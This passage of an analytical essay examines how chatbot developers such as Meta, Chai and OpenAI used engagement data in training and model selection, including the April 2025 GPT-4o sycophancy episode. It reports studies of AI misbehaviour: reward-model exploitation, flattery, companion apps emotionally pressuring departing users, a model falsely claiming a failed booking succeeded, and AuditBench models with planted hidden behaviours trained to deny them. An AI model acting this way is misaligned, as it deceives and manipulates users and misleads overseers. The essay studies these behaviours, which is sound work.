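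The role of real user behaviour is less clear. According to the paper's overview, the reward also included models that predict what users do. According to later sections, the team "ultimately" used only two of these models, which predicted whether users would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up, and used them only to choose training examples. The team attributes this decision partly to the "failure of the V12 experiment", meaning the twelfth version. This explains the final recipe, but not whether V12 or an earlier version had such predictions in its reward.

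Nie and colleagues seem to contradict themselves within a single section, writing that the nature of engagement metrics makes "direct optimization impossible" and that their models are "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". The statements are consistent if the first is about the reward and the second is about the purpose of the whole project, but a newspaper could quote either one without the other.

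### What the A/B tests on Meta's characters decided

Nie and colleagues developed fifteen versions between January 2024 and April 2025, eight of them after the public launch. They ran week-long A/B tests comparing each of these eight with the model then in use. The figures are relative changes in breadth (how often users are active) and depth (how much active users use the product). For example, if users had been active in 20% of the periods in the test, a breadth gain of 8.8% would bring that to 21.8%.

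| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.38% | +3.5% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| V15 | +0.41% | +5.0% |

According to the paper's table, six of the eight improved both metrics, though the introduction gives the number as seven. Only V10, V11, V13 and V14 had gains in both that were clearly larger than the statistical error.

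These gains don't all come from the chatbot's training. In V9, Meta let the characters draw pictures on request, and the paper attributes a breadth gain of 1.7% to this change, equal to V9's total gain. In V10, the characters began to send pictures unasked, which Nie and colleagues call the main reason for V10's gain. A leaked slide with the V10 result would be good evidence that Meta measured engagement, but it could mislead a reader about how much of the gain came from training.

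V12 is the most instructive version because its reward rose while its engagement fell. A reward model based on conversations with real users scored V12's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, the highest figure for any version. A reward model based on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time, and depth fell in the live test. The team concluded that V12 had learned to exploit the first reward model. It decided that a new version should win less than 65% of such comparisons and treated a higher figure as a warning sign.

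The paper reports that V13 to V15 kept to this limit. But V14 scored 68.1% on the measure that gave V12 its 70.7%, and V14 then had the largest breadth gain of any version. V14 scored 64% on a second reward model, which may be the figure the team meant. Another passage gives the limit as 70%. These apparent discrepancies are a reason to check even published rules against the published results.

A/B tests also influenced how the team trained later versions. Besides comparing two reinforcement learning methods, the team compared prompts from recent conversations with prompts from conversations with older models. Training on the recent prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth, and the team made them part of its training method.

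A new model had to pass automated safety checks and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers, before Meta launched it. Nie and colleagues give no such rule for engagement, such as a minimum gain, and don't say what happened to V12 after its bad result. V12 is listed among the "deployed" models with a release date, but it may have reached only the test group. Nie and colleagues do mention "launch thresholds" for engagement, which sound like release requirements, in the period before the product's public release in July 2024. At that stage, annotators compared versions side by side, and the team ran small A/B tests of V2, V3 and V4 on breadth and depth. The paper doesn't specify the thresholds or which of these measures they applied to.

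### The four systems in the grid

The grid now needs another column for engagement data that developers used to rank answers, select training examples or help choose a reward. A design goal such as XiaoIce's belongs under "business target".

| Metric or signal | Training reward | A/B selection | Release gate | Business target | Other use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation length or continuation | | Chai, probably XiaoIce | | XiaoIce | Ranking answers (Chai, XiaoIce's picture comments); choosing training examples (Meta's characters) |
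| Return visits, including breadth | | Meta's characters | | Chai, Meta's characters | Choosing hearts as the reward (Meta AI) |
| Depth of use | | Probably Meta's characters | | Meta's characters | |
| Number of active users | | Probably XiaoIce | | XiaoIce | |
| User rating (not an engagement metric) | Meta AI | | Meta AI (proposed) | | Choosing training examples (Meta's characters) |
| Annotators' opinion of what is engaging (not an engagement metric) | Meta's characters | | | | Ranking answers (XiaoIce) |

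"Probably" marks cases in which the developers compared versions on a metric but did not state that the better number won.

The training reward column is empty for all four engagement metrics. With the possible exception of V12, none of these papers describes a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning on predictions of how much people would use it. This is surprising, since three of the four teams say engagement was their goal, but they may have had practical reasons not to train this way. For instance, Nie and colleagues found that users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer. A model trained on predicted thumbs-ups would therefore learn to give long answers when it should ask what the user means.

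### The facts that settle a metric's role

None of the four papers is complete, but together they show which facts an outsider needs. There are only a few:

- **The label.** What had to happen for an answer to count as good, and who or what recorded it? Chai's rule about the last K answers is a full definition. "Engaging" alone isn't, because in one paper it means that the user kept writing and in another that an annotator liked the answer better.
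- **The reward formula, and the model it trained.** The formula should list every signal with its weight. Han and colleagues publish the weights for all three of their versions. Nie and colleagues publish the formula for training the reward model but not how they combined its score with other signals, which is why V12 remains unclear. It also matters which model the training changed, as Chai's case shows.
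- **The selection rule.** Which number decided what happened to a version, and how good did it have to be? Chai's rule for entering the 30-day test is an example. A table of A/B results is no substitute, because a company can measure a metric and then decide on other grounds, as Microsoft seems to have done with its module for emotions.

Each of these facts must come with a version number or a date.

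A reward formula can also show what was not rewarded. The formula for XiaoIce's neural network has no term for conversation length, so the number of turns was not a reward for that part of the system, regardless of the introduction's statements about optimizing. A complete list of reward signals would provide the same evidence for a modern chatbot if each signal were defined, but an undefined entry such as "user satisfaction" would give us little information.

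A developer could provide all this in a few lines, as in this invented example: "For version 12, we chose fine-tuning examples partly with a model trained to predict whether the user would write again within ten minutes. We did not use its predictions in the reward, which combined annotator rankings (weight 0.8) and safety (0.2). We launched the version because it had the highest seven-day return rate of three candidates." Without seeing any code or user data, a reader would learn that the developer used return rate for A/B selection and used predicted continuation to help choose fine-tuning examples but not in the reward. The XiaoIce paper is more than thirty pages long, yet a reader still has to work out the role of its main metric from details about individual components.

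### Why other companies may have done something different

These papers describe how Meta and Chai used engagement data. They don't establish that OpenAI, Character.AI or the rest of the industry used it the same way.

Two Meta teams working at around the same time made opposite choices about using predicted reactions as rewards. Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Meta AI on predicted hearts. Nie and colleagues also tried models that predicted hearts and thumbs-ups, but decided they were unsuitable as direct rewards and settled on annotators' rankings. One Meta team's practice is therefore a poor guide to another's, and a worse guide to a competitor's.

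The products also differ. XiaoIce, Chai and Meta's characters are made for companionship and entertainment, and long conversations are much of what they offer. Nie and colleagues contrast them with assistants such as ChatGPT, which people expect to be knowledgeable and helpful. A company that sells an assistant may still want people to come back every day, but it has less reason to want long conversations.

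Companies also choose what to publish, so these four systems are not a random sample. A developer who had trained a chatbot on predicted return visits and found that it manipulated lonely users would have little incentive to publish the result, so the empty column in the grid is weak evidence that nobody rewards engagement. Nie and colleagues complain that the development of conversational AI remains largely opaque, and name Character.AI and Replika as popular products whose methods are unknown.

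Two of the paper's authors had moved to OpenAI by the time it came out, and one had moved to xAI, though all three did this work at Meta. OpenAI therefore employs people who know how to improve a chatbot's engagement figures, but the paper contains nothing about whether OpenAI has asked them to do so.

The papers show that developers can predict from the text alone whether a user will continue, rank answers by that prediction and measure the effect on return visits within a month. A company accused of using these methods therefore can't credibly claim that they don't exist. But showing that it used them requires evidence about its own models.

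## What a chatbot's behaviour, system prompt and self-description reveal about its training

Most people who suspect a company of training its chatbot for engagement have never seen the company's reward formula or A/B tests, but they can read the chatbot's answers and ask it how its developers trained it. Sometimes they can also get its system prompt, the instructions that the company places before every conversation.

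Critics often point to three habits: flattery, questions that invite another message, and emotional pressure on users who say goodbye. All three could keep people talking, but each has at least five possible causes, and only two of those involve an engagement metric. These invented examples show how each cause might work:

| Cause | Flattery | Follow-up questions | Pressure at goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
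| Rater preferences | Raters choose answers that agree with them | Raters think questions show interest | Raters like a character that seems attached to them |
| Example data | Example answers open with praise | Examples come from customer service | Examples come from romance novels |
| System prompt | "Be warm and encouraging" | "Offer a next step" | "You are a jealous girlfriend" |
| A/B selection on engagement | The most flattering candidate brought back the most users | The candidate with the most questions had the longest sessions | Users of the clingiest candidate stayed longest |
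| Engagement reward | Flattery raised the predicted chance of a return visit | Questions raised the predicted chance of another message | Pleading raised the predicted chance of another message |

### Flattery without an engagement metric

Human approval was an early suspected cause of sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied a dataset from Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, in which people had chosen between pairs of answers. They used 23 features of each pair to predict which answer the person had preferred. Their predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as accurate as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Other things being equal, people preferred the answer that matched the user's beliefs.

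Williams and colleagues found that training on approval can produce much more extreme behaviour. When simulated users asked political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with any view. Other simulated users tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. They gave bad feedback when the model reported the failure, so it learned to claim that it had made the booking. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the false claims stopped, but the model began to talk users out of their trips instead. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so training didn't reward the model for prolonging them.

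Real people seem to reward flattery less consistently. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, compared preferred and rejected answers in three datasets. In Anthropic's, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%.

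Preferring agreement is also reasonable when the user is right, so cases in which the user makes an invalid moral claim are more informative. In those cases, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, whereas the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Whether approval rewards flattery therefore depends on who is judging. The researchers didn't train a model on these choices, and heavy training on a weak preference could still create a strong habit.

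An AI judge can also reward flattery by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one small Llama model on rules for the value and another on rules for its opposite. The models trained towards the values wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the models trained towards the opposites. The gap is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce one. But it appeared for all 20, even though none of the rewards measured how much anyone used the model.

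The best evidence about example data comes from three open models whose developers published the versions from each stage of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, gave all these versions the same tests. On one test, which includes requests for personal advice, sycophancy scores were 41–53% after pre-training and 74–84% after fine-tuning on example answers. Training on preferences then changed the scores by at most four points. On a test of agreement with users' opinions, one model's largest increase, 11.7 points, came in a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

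These models are small, with at most eight billion parameters. Larger chatbots that had been trained on preferences wrote many of the example answers, so some of the flattery may come from human approval after all. Still, the models flatter users even though the published stages of their training don't include a reward for usage.

Flattery is weak evidence that a chatbot was trained with an engagement reward if chatbots trained without one often flatter users too. Suppose that 80% of those chatbots do. Even if every chatbot trained with an engagement reward flattered its users, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.8 = 1.25. Observing flattery would then raise the probability that a chatbot had such a reward from 50% to about 56%.

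### Questions that invite another message

A chatbot that ends every answer with a question may have picked up the habit from tasks in which it needed to ask. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained partly on customer service and similar tasks with a simulated user, who often left out necessary information. Afterwards, the model also asked unnecessary questions in other conversations. Its developers reduced the habit by adding reward penalties for unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions, and for asking for clarification when the model should have answered.

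The developers describe both habits as common ways to exploit their reward for helpfulness, so training on approval may encourage questions too. On Meta AI, however, training on predicted hearts roughly halved the number of follow-up questions. The effect seems to depend on how people express approval. Users who leave a heart at the end of a chat reward the model for ending it, while a judge who compares two answers may prefer the one that offers more help.

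The content of the questions can provide a little more evidence. Training on customer service should mostly produce requests for missing details, such as a date or a budget. A reward for continued conversation would also favour teasers, such as "Do you want to know the mistake most people make?" But teasers could also come from a system prompt or example answers. Checking whether the chatbot asks more questions when a user seems about to leave would be more informative.

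### Pressure on users who say goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp ran a test of this kind on six companion apps. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. Across three sets of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and it was higher in longer chats.

For the main audit, the language model GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two people checked them for emotional manipulation. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. The widely quoted average of 37% covers these five apps and excludes the sixth, a wellness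 app called Flourish, which had no manipulative replies.

The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and choose a farewell message to send. The companion answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative lines, and participants could leave or continue. The table compares how common each tactic was in the apps with how well it worked in the experiment. (Some replies combined several tactics.)

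| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent after the goodbye |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 |
| Claiming to need the user | 21.1% | 0.93 |
| Pressing for an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.60 |
| Holding the user back ("Grabs you by the arm") | 13.4% | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3.2% | not tested |
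| Neutral goodbye | | 0.23 |

About three quarters of the participants who wrote again after a manipulative line repeated that they wanted to leave, so people didn't stay because they enjoyed it. The experiment gives good evidence that these lines prolong conversations, but it doesn't explain how the apps came to use them. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether optimization, prompting or fine-tuning is responsible.

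These numbers are slight evidence against strong optimization for messages after a goodbye. Hinting that the user would miss something worked best by far, yet the two most common tactics worked worst. If the chatbots had been trained with an effective reward for keeping users after a goodbye, that hint should have been much more common. This evidence is weak because the experiment tested only one line for each tactic, and the apps' users may react differently from the participants.

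The differences between the apps are also hard to interpret. Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps, although its developers had earlier picked answers to keep users talking. They may have changed their method between their 2023 paper and the audit. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random. A character's description may call for a possessive lover, which a model with no engagement training could play well. Flourish fits the idea that commercial motives matter, but it is a single app with a different purpose.

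It also matters which engagement metric a critic has in mind. In a final experiment, people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the line about grabbing the user's arm and 43 after the hint. If people act on these intentions, a company that selected models for session length might keep the arm-grabbing line, while one that selected for return visits would probably remove it.

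### What a leaked system prompt can establish

A chatbot processes its system prompt along with the user's message each time it answers. The prompt can change the answer but not the model's parameters, so a company can rewrite it in an afternoon without retraining the model. A leaked prompt is therefore evidence of what the company wanted from the chatbot at the time, which may differ from what the company rewarded in training.

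When users complained about flattery after the GPT-4o update of April 2025, Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched the model with a system message that had unintended effects, and had now found a fix. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, obtained the system prompts from before and after the change from a user known for extracting hidden prompts, and compared them. The older one instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences and included the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking."

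An extracted prompt can be inaccurate, since a chatbot may invent part of the text. McLaughlin's statement confirmed that OpenAI had changed the prompt, but Willison noted the next day that the company hadn't confirmed whether removing the line about the user's "vibe" was part of the fix. He had decided to believe it was, since OpenAI hadn't denied it. OpenAI also withdrew the whole update and, in its first statement, promised changes to both training techniques and system prompts, so the prompt was probably not the only cause.

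Some commentators also drew conclusions about training. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, quoted Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, as saying that "sycophancy RLHF is needed" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). The newsletter inferred that OpenAI had instructed its human raters to reinforce flattery. But an outsider's opinion about what is needed is poor evidence of what OpenAI told its raters, and the removed lines about tone don't provide better evidence. Even if the inference were correct, it wouldn't show that OpenAI trained for engagement, because it concerns ratings.

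A company might put "match the user's vibe" in a system prompt because it wants people to come back, or because it thinks a stiff chatbot is unpleasant, so the line doesn't establish an engagement aim. It may even be slight evidence against a training reward for matching the user's tone, since a model that already did so would need the instruction less. An instruction to "keep the user chatting as long as possible" would be strong evidence of a business goal, but it still wouldn't show that training rewarded session length.

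If a developer also sells direct access to its model, outsiders can run the model without the developer's system prompt. A behaviour that then disappears probably came from the prompt. If the behaviour remains, it more likely came from training, provided that the developer sells the same version it uses in its app.

Many chatbots store facts about their users and add them to the conversation, which can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models by placing a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's question. The rate of inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. A screenshot of a flattering answer may therefore partly reflect what the chatbot has stored about the person who took it, and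 testing with a new account reduces this influence.

### Asking the chatbot

A language model normally can't look up the records of its own training. When people ask a chatbot whether its developers trained it to keep users talking, it produces an answer that fits what it has learned, which may include news articles about addictive chatbots and replies its developers wanted it to give. People sometimes post the answer when the chatbot says yes.

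The wording of the question can also determine the answer. Yang and colleagues tested three models, and the final versions agreed with the user's stated opinion in more than 91% of cases, where 50% would be neutral. Those questions were about politics, philosophy and language technology, but a user who writes "I know they trained you to keep me hooked" is likely to get the same kind of agreement.

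A chatbot's explanations of its own behaviour can be wrong even if nobody asks a leading question. Williams and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning before it answered simulated users with harmful wishes. The model almost always justified its bad advice by appealing to the user's well-being, although its training had rewarded it for getting positive feedback. When asked afterwards to explain its harmful answers, it generally presented them as harmless.

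Models can sometimes describe their own habits, though. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have hidden behaviours and found that the models often admitted to these when asked. After further training not to confess, the models admitted to the behaviours far less often but still showed them. A denial from a commercial chatbot is weak evidence too, because its developer may have trained it to deny.

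A chatbot's admission about its training can also come from documents in its training data. *AuditBench* planted a behaviour in some of its models by training them on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictional chatbot had shown that behaviour. When told that they were this chatbot, the models behaved as described. A commercial chatbot trained on thousands of articles about engagement training could similarly say that it was trained that way.

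A chatbot's self-report would be stronger evidence if it gave the same answer in new conversations, both to neutral questions and to questions that suggested the opposite. A specific detail would also help, such as the name of an internal metric that a company document later confirmed. The best check would be to ask the same questions of models whose training is known. If 60% of the models trained with an engagement reward reported one, and only 5% of the others did, such a report would have a likelihood ratio of 12 in favour of an engagement reward.

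### Audits of models with planted behaviours

An auditor can do much more than ask a chatbot about itself. Earlier research on such audits had only a handful of test models, so Sheshadri and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, built 56. They started with an open Llama model with 70 billion parameters and trained each copy to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, emotional bonding or a secret political loyalty. They made four versions for each behaviour, using either example chats or invented documents to instil it and then one of two kinds of training to discourage the model from confessing to it.

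The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers told it that the model it was auditing had a hidden behaviour, and let it make ten guesses at the end of its investigation. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated each audit 16 times with each set of tools.

With ordinary chat access, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It removed the usual chat format and had the model continue many different pieces of raw text written by another model. Two related tools also helped. One supplied the first words of the model's answer and reached 51.6%, and the other had the model write the user's next message and reached 53.2%. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity performed worse overall, and one meant to make the model more honest reduced success to 22.3%.

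Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The raw-text tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents. It helped much less for models trained on example chats, and its advantage largely disappeared with the stronger training against confessions.

Flattery and emotional bonding were among the easiest behaviours to find, because they appeared in ordinary answers. An outside researcher with a normal account can probably show, then, that a chatbot flatters people. Finding less visible behaviours may require control over the raw text that goes into the model, which a consumer app doesn't offer.

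However, the auditor only had to name the behaviour, not explain its cause. The flattery in these models came from example chats or documents, not from any engagement metric. An auditor could have correctly identified the flattery and still wrongly concluded that the developers had rewarded return visits.

To look for causes of sycophancy, Yang and colleagues needed the training data and the model versions from each stage of training. They measured how a model's internal activity differed when it agreed with a user's opinion and when it disagreed. They scored samples of the training data by how strongly they produced the same pattern. The fine-tuning examples and the preference data had similar average scores, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. The four datasets with the highest scores also came from fine-tuning in every case. Yang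 and colleagues caution that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset caused the sycophancy. For a commercial chatbot, this analysis would require the company's cooperation, and identifying an engagement reward would also require the training records.

A real engagement reward could be harder to find than a planted behaviour. It would usually be one of several rewards and might slightly change hundreds of habits, including good ones such as clear writing. The effects might also appear only with certain users, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. The researchers suggest looking for such behaviour in the model's answers to its own training prompts, but outsiders rarely have those prompts.

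In other ways, a real reward might be easier to find. A company may never have trained its chatbot to hide the habits that the reward produced, and outsiders can compare successive versions over millions of conversations. The auditor in *AuditBench* was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better.

In a more direct test, researchers could train one model on predicted return visits and another on predicted thumbs-ups until both flattered users equally often, then see whether auditors could tell which model had been trained on which signal.

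## What OpenAI's statements and press reports establish about the April 2025 GPT-4o update

OpenAI and its employees have disclosed a good deal about the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which is useful because a chatbot's habits rarely reveal how its developers trained it. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, users complained that it praised them excessively, and by Monday the company was restoring the previous version. In early coverage, Fortune guessed that the flattery was "likely a result of OpenAI trying to optimize the bot for engagement". OpenAI then published two explanations within days, and reporters later interviewed people who had worked on the model.

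### A new reward for thumbs ratings

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI writes that the update "introduced an additional reward signal" based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is the best public statement about the update's training, because OpenAI knows its own reward signals, had no incentive to admit to a bad one, and tied this one to a particular version.

OpenAI didn't publish the weight of the new thumbs signal. It believes that the changes in the update together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. The developer could have added the new signal and left the primary reward's weight unchanged, or it could have cut that weight to make room. In an invented example, the primary reward scores a flattering answer one point below an honest one, and a model trained on this reward alone flatters in 10% of its answers. The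 thumbs reward scores the flattering answer one point higher and is added with a weight of 0.3. The strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, β, is 0.5. If the primary reward keeps its weight of 1, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of exp(0.3/0.5) ≈ 1.8, and the model flatters in about 17% of its answers. If the primary weight is cut to 0.7, the factor is exp(0.6/0.5) ≈ 3.3 and the share is about 27%. OpenAI's wording fits both cases, and neither involves a measure of how much people use the product.

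Thumbs ratings may also be only part of the cause. The update included changes to memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI suspects that the combination made the model more sycophantic. It called this an "early assessment" a week after the release.

Employees gave similar explanations under their own names. VentureBeat (2025) reports that Will Depue, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said training on short-term feedback had caused the problem. It also reports that Joanne Jang, who led the team responsible for the chatbot's tone, acknowledged on Reddit that giving such feedback too much weight had been a mistake.

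### Whether OpenAI had trained on thumbs ratings before

In its 29 April post, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as one of the ways it normally teaches its models to apply its principles. It said its mistake in this update was that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, it wrote that the update had introduced a signal based on thumbs feedback. Willison took the later post to mean that OpenAI had never used the ratings this way before, which surprised him because it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

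The two posts can both be right. OpenAI may have used thumbs ratings earlier to choose example answers or to train a more general reward model, and turned them into a separate reward only in April. "Additional" could also mean that the company added a second thumbs signal to an older one. Or the April post may be loosely worded, since it was a short public apology written while OpenAI was still repairing the product.

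If the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was new in the April update, restoring the March version removed it. But the March version flattered people too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and according to the New York Times these included the March version. So a reward introduced in April can't explain all of the flattery. Earlier training on user feedback could explain the rest, and so could the example answers used in fine-tuning.

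### The test that HH won

According to its May post, OpenAI judged the A/B test by ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the model "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

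Thumbs ratings were therefore both a training reward for the update and a measure in its A/B test. A model trained to get thumbs-ups should do well in a test that counts them, even if the ratings no longer reflect quality, so the good result was weaker evidence for the update than it must have looked.

OpenAI doesn't specify the usage patterns, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report one in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. According to their account, engineers made many versions of the update with slightly different recipes, and a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety went into A/B tests. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers of one version, called HH internally,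 and were more likely to return to it daily. The tone team, called Model Behavior, thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going. The reporters write that "performance metrics won out over vibes", and HH became the April update.

There is good evidence that OpenAI measured return visits. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times on the record that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product each hour, day, week and month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the daily and weekly return rate had become an important metric by April 2025, when Turley oversaw the update.

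It is harder to tell whether the return rate determined the choice, because HH led on both user preferences and return visits, and OpenAI would have picked it on either measure. If another candidate had brought more people back but users had liked its answers less, OpenAI's choice would have shown which measure the company valued more. The Times doesn't report such a case or the size of HH's lead.

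OpenAI also describes deciding whether to withhold a single update, while the Times describes several candidates competing. Both could have happened, one after the other, but only the competition is A/B selection. The decision to launch would count as a release gate if HH had to reach a set result. OpenAI calls its safety tests "blocking" but doesn't use the word for its A/B tests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technology officials of US agencies, lists the threshold for deployment and the approval process as open questions.

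Choosing the best of a handful of similar models should change very little, as the earlier example with five candidates showed. But differences between the training recipes could have made the choice matter much more. If HH was the only candidate with the thumbs reward, or the one that gave it the most weight, the company also chose how much its training would reward approval when it chose HH. Return visits might then have influenced the reward without being part of it. The Times doesn't explain how the recipes differed.

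According to the reporters, employees who examined HH afterwards concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This matches OpenAI's explanation, which also points to user approval. It isn't clear whether "liked" refers only to the thumbs-up button.

### What OpenAI denied in August

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI published a post about what it optimizes ChatGPT for. What OpenAI denied in the post was narrower than optimizing for engagement, though people often quote the post as denying that.

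OpenAI wrote that "instead of measuring success by time spent or clicks", it cares more about whether people accomplish what they came to do. This statement is about business targets and covers two metrics. The words "care more" also allow for OpenAI caring somewhat about time spent. The company added that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked, so a claim that OpenAI aims for long sessions would need evidence strong enough to outweigh this.

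In the post, OpenAI says it continues to "pay attention" to whether people return, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. A company could write this whether it only monitors the return rate or also uses it to choose between models or even to train them. The post doesn't mention reward signals or A/B tests. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokeswoman, used almost the same words when she answered the Times in November, so her reply adds nothing to the post.

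The post is also weak evidence about the April update, because it appeared more than three months later and OpenAI wrote in it that it had since "changed how we use feedback". It does support the company's earlier account of the mistake, as OpenAI wrote that it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

In April, OpenAI announced that it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when it collects and uses feedback, but didn't define the term. It could ask people a month later whether an answer had helped them, which would be another user rating. It could also count return visits, which is much easier and which the company already treats as a sign of usefulness. If it did, it would have tried to fix the problems of training on approval by training on engagement. No source reports that OpenAI did this, and the company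 could easily rule it out.

### LUPO and the growth in daily users

The Wall Street Journal gives more detail about training. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes a shift at OpenAI towards training on user feedback. The newspaper Mint reprinted the opening of the report, and Low (2025) reposted more of it in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. The repost is probably accurate, because it matches Mint's text where the two overlap and also matches the excerpts on a blog by ziyunli.

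According to Schechner and colleagues, ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on these choices. People involved in the training told the reporters that the method's internal name was LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". One of them said the company trained a language model to copy users' preferences, after which "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score". This describes reinforcement learning against a reward model, with a user rating as the metric. The description includes no measure of whether the user wrote another message or came back the next day.

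These people worked on the training, so they are well placed to know about a reward. Their account goes further than OpenAI's May post, which mentions side-by-side preferences only as a measure in A/B tests. In reply to the Journal, a spokeswoman said that OpenAI carefully balances user feedback with expert review and other checks. The company also said it had adjusted its training so that feedback signals would not become too powerful. OpenAI did not dispute the account of LUPO in either reply, and the second strongly suggests that such signals were part of the training.

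The Journal described the method again in February 2026, in a report republished by To Vima. The newspaper attributes the description to people who "previously told the Journal" about it, so this isn't a second confirmation. The figure also changed slightly, from comparisons shown millions of times a day to "millions of head-to-head comparisons" with no time period given.

Both reports link GPT-4o to growth in daily users. In December, the Journal wrote that user feedback had significantly boosted engagement, measured by daily active users on internal dashboards, and quoted someone who had worked on the model calling the increase a "'wow' bump". Managers also praised GPT-4o's contribution in town-hall meetings and on Slack. According to the February report, people inside OpenAI credited the model with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

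A rise in daily users doesn't show that the developer was aiming for one, because more people will probably use a model if they like its answers. At Chai, for example, retention rose although none of the company's reward models had learned from return visits. Employees celebrating the increase afterwards shows only that the company was pleased. Daily users were an objective only if the number affected a decision, such as which model to launch or which reward to keep.

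Even the outcome is a little uncertain, because GPT-4o became the default model in May 2024 and most people who joined ChatGPT in the following year used it whether or not it had attracted them. OpenAI could have separated the model's contribution from other causes by keeping some users on an older version, but neither report explains how it did this.

One passage by Schechner and colleagues suggests that growth may have influenced training, but it can be read two ways. They report that early versions trained heavily on user signals had barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but that one did far better than expected when OpenAI entered it anonymously on LM Arena, the public comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena. They then write that the model's "success with users" led engineers to keep relying on user signals in later updates, despite warnings from some employees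 that overusing them could make the model unsafe. If success meant more daily users, then an engagement metric helped keep a rating in the reward, much as Meta's researchers chose hearts partly because they were linked to retention. But success may instead have meant winning votes on LM Arena, in which case engineers kept training on user ratings because the model was rated well.

### Two code oranges and a code red

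The clearest engagement target in the press reports comes from a memo about another period. According to Quartz, OpenAI uses yellow, orange and red to indicate how urgently a product needs improving. It declared at least two "code oranges" in 2025, with nearly opposite purposes. The Journal reports one in the spring, in response to sycophancy, and another in October, to speed up ChatGPT's growth.

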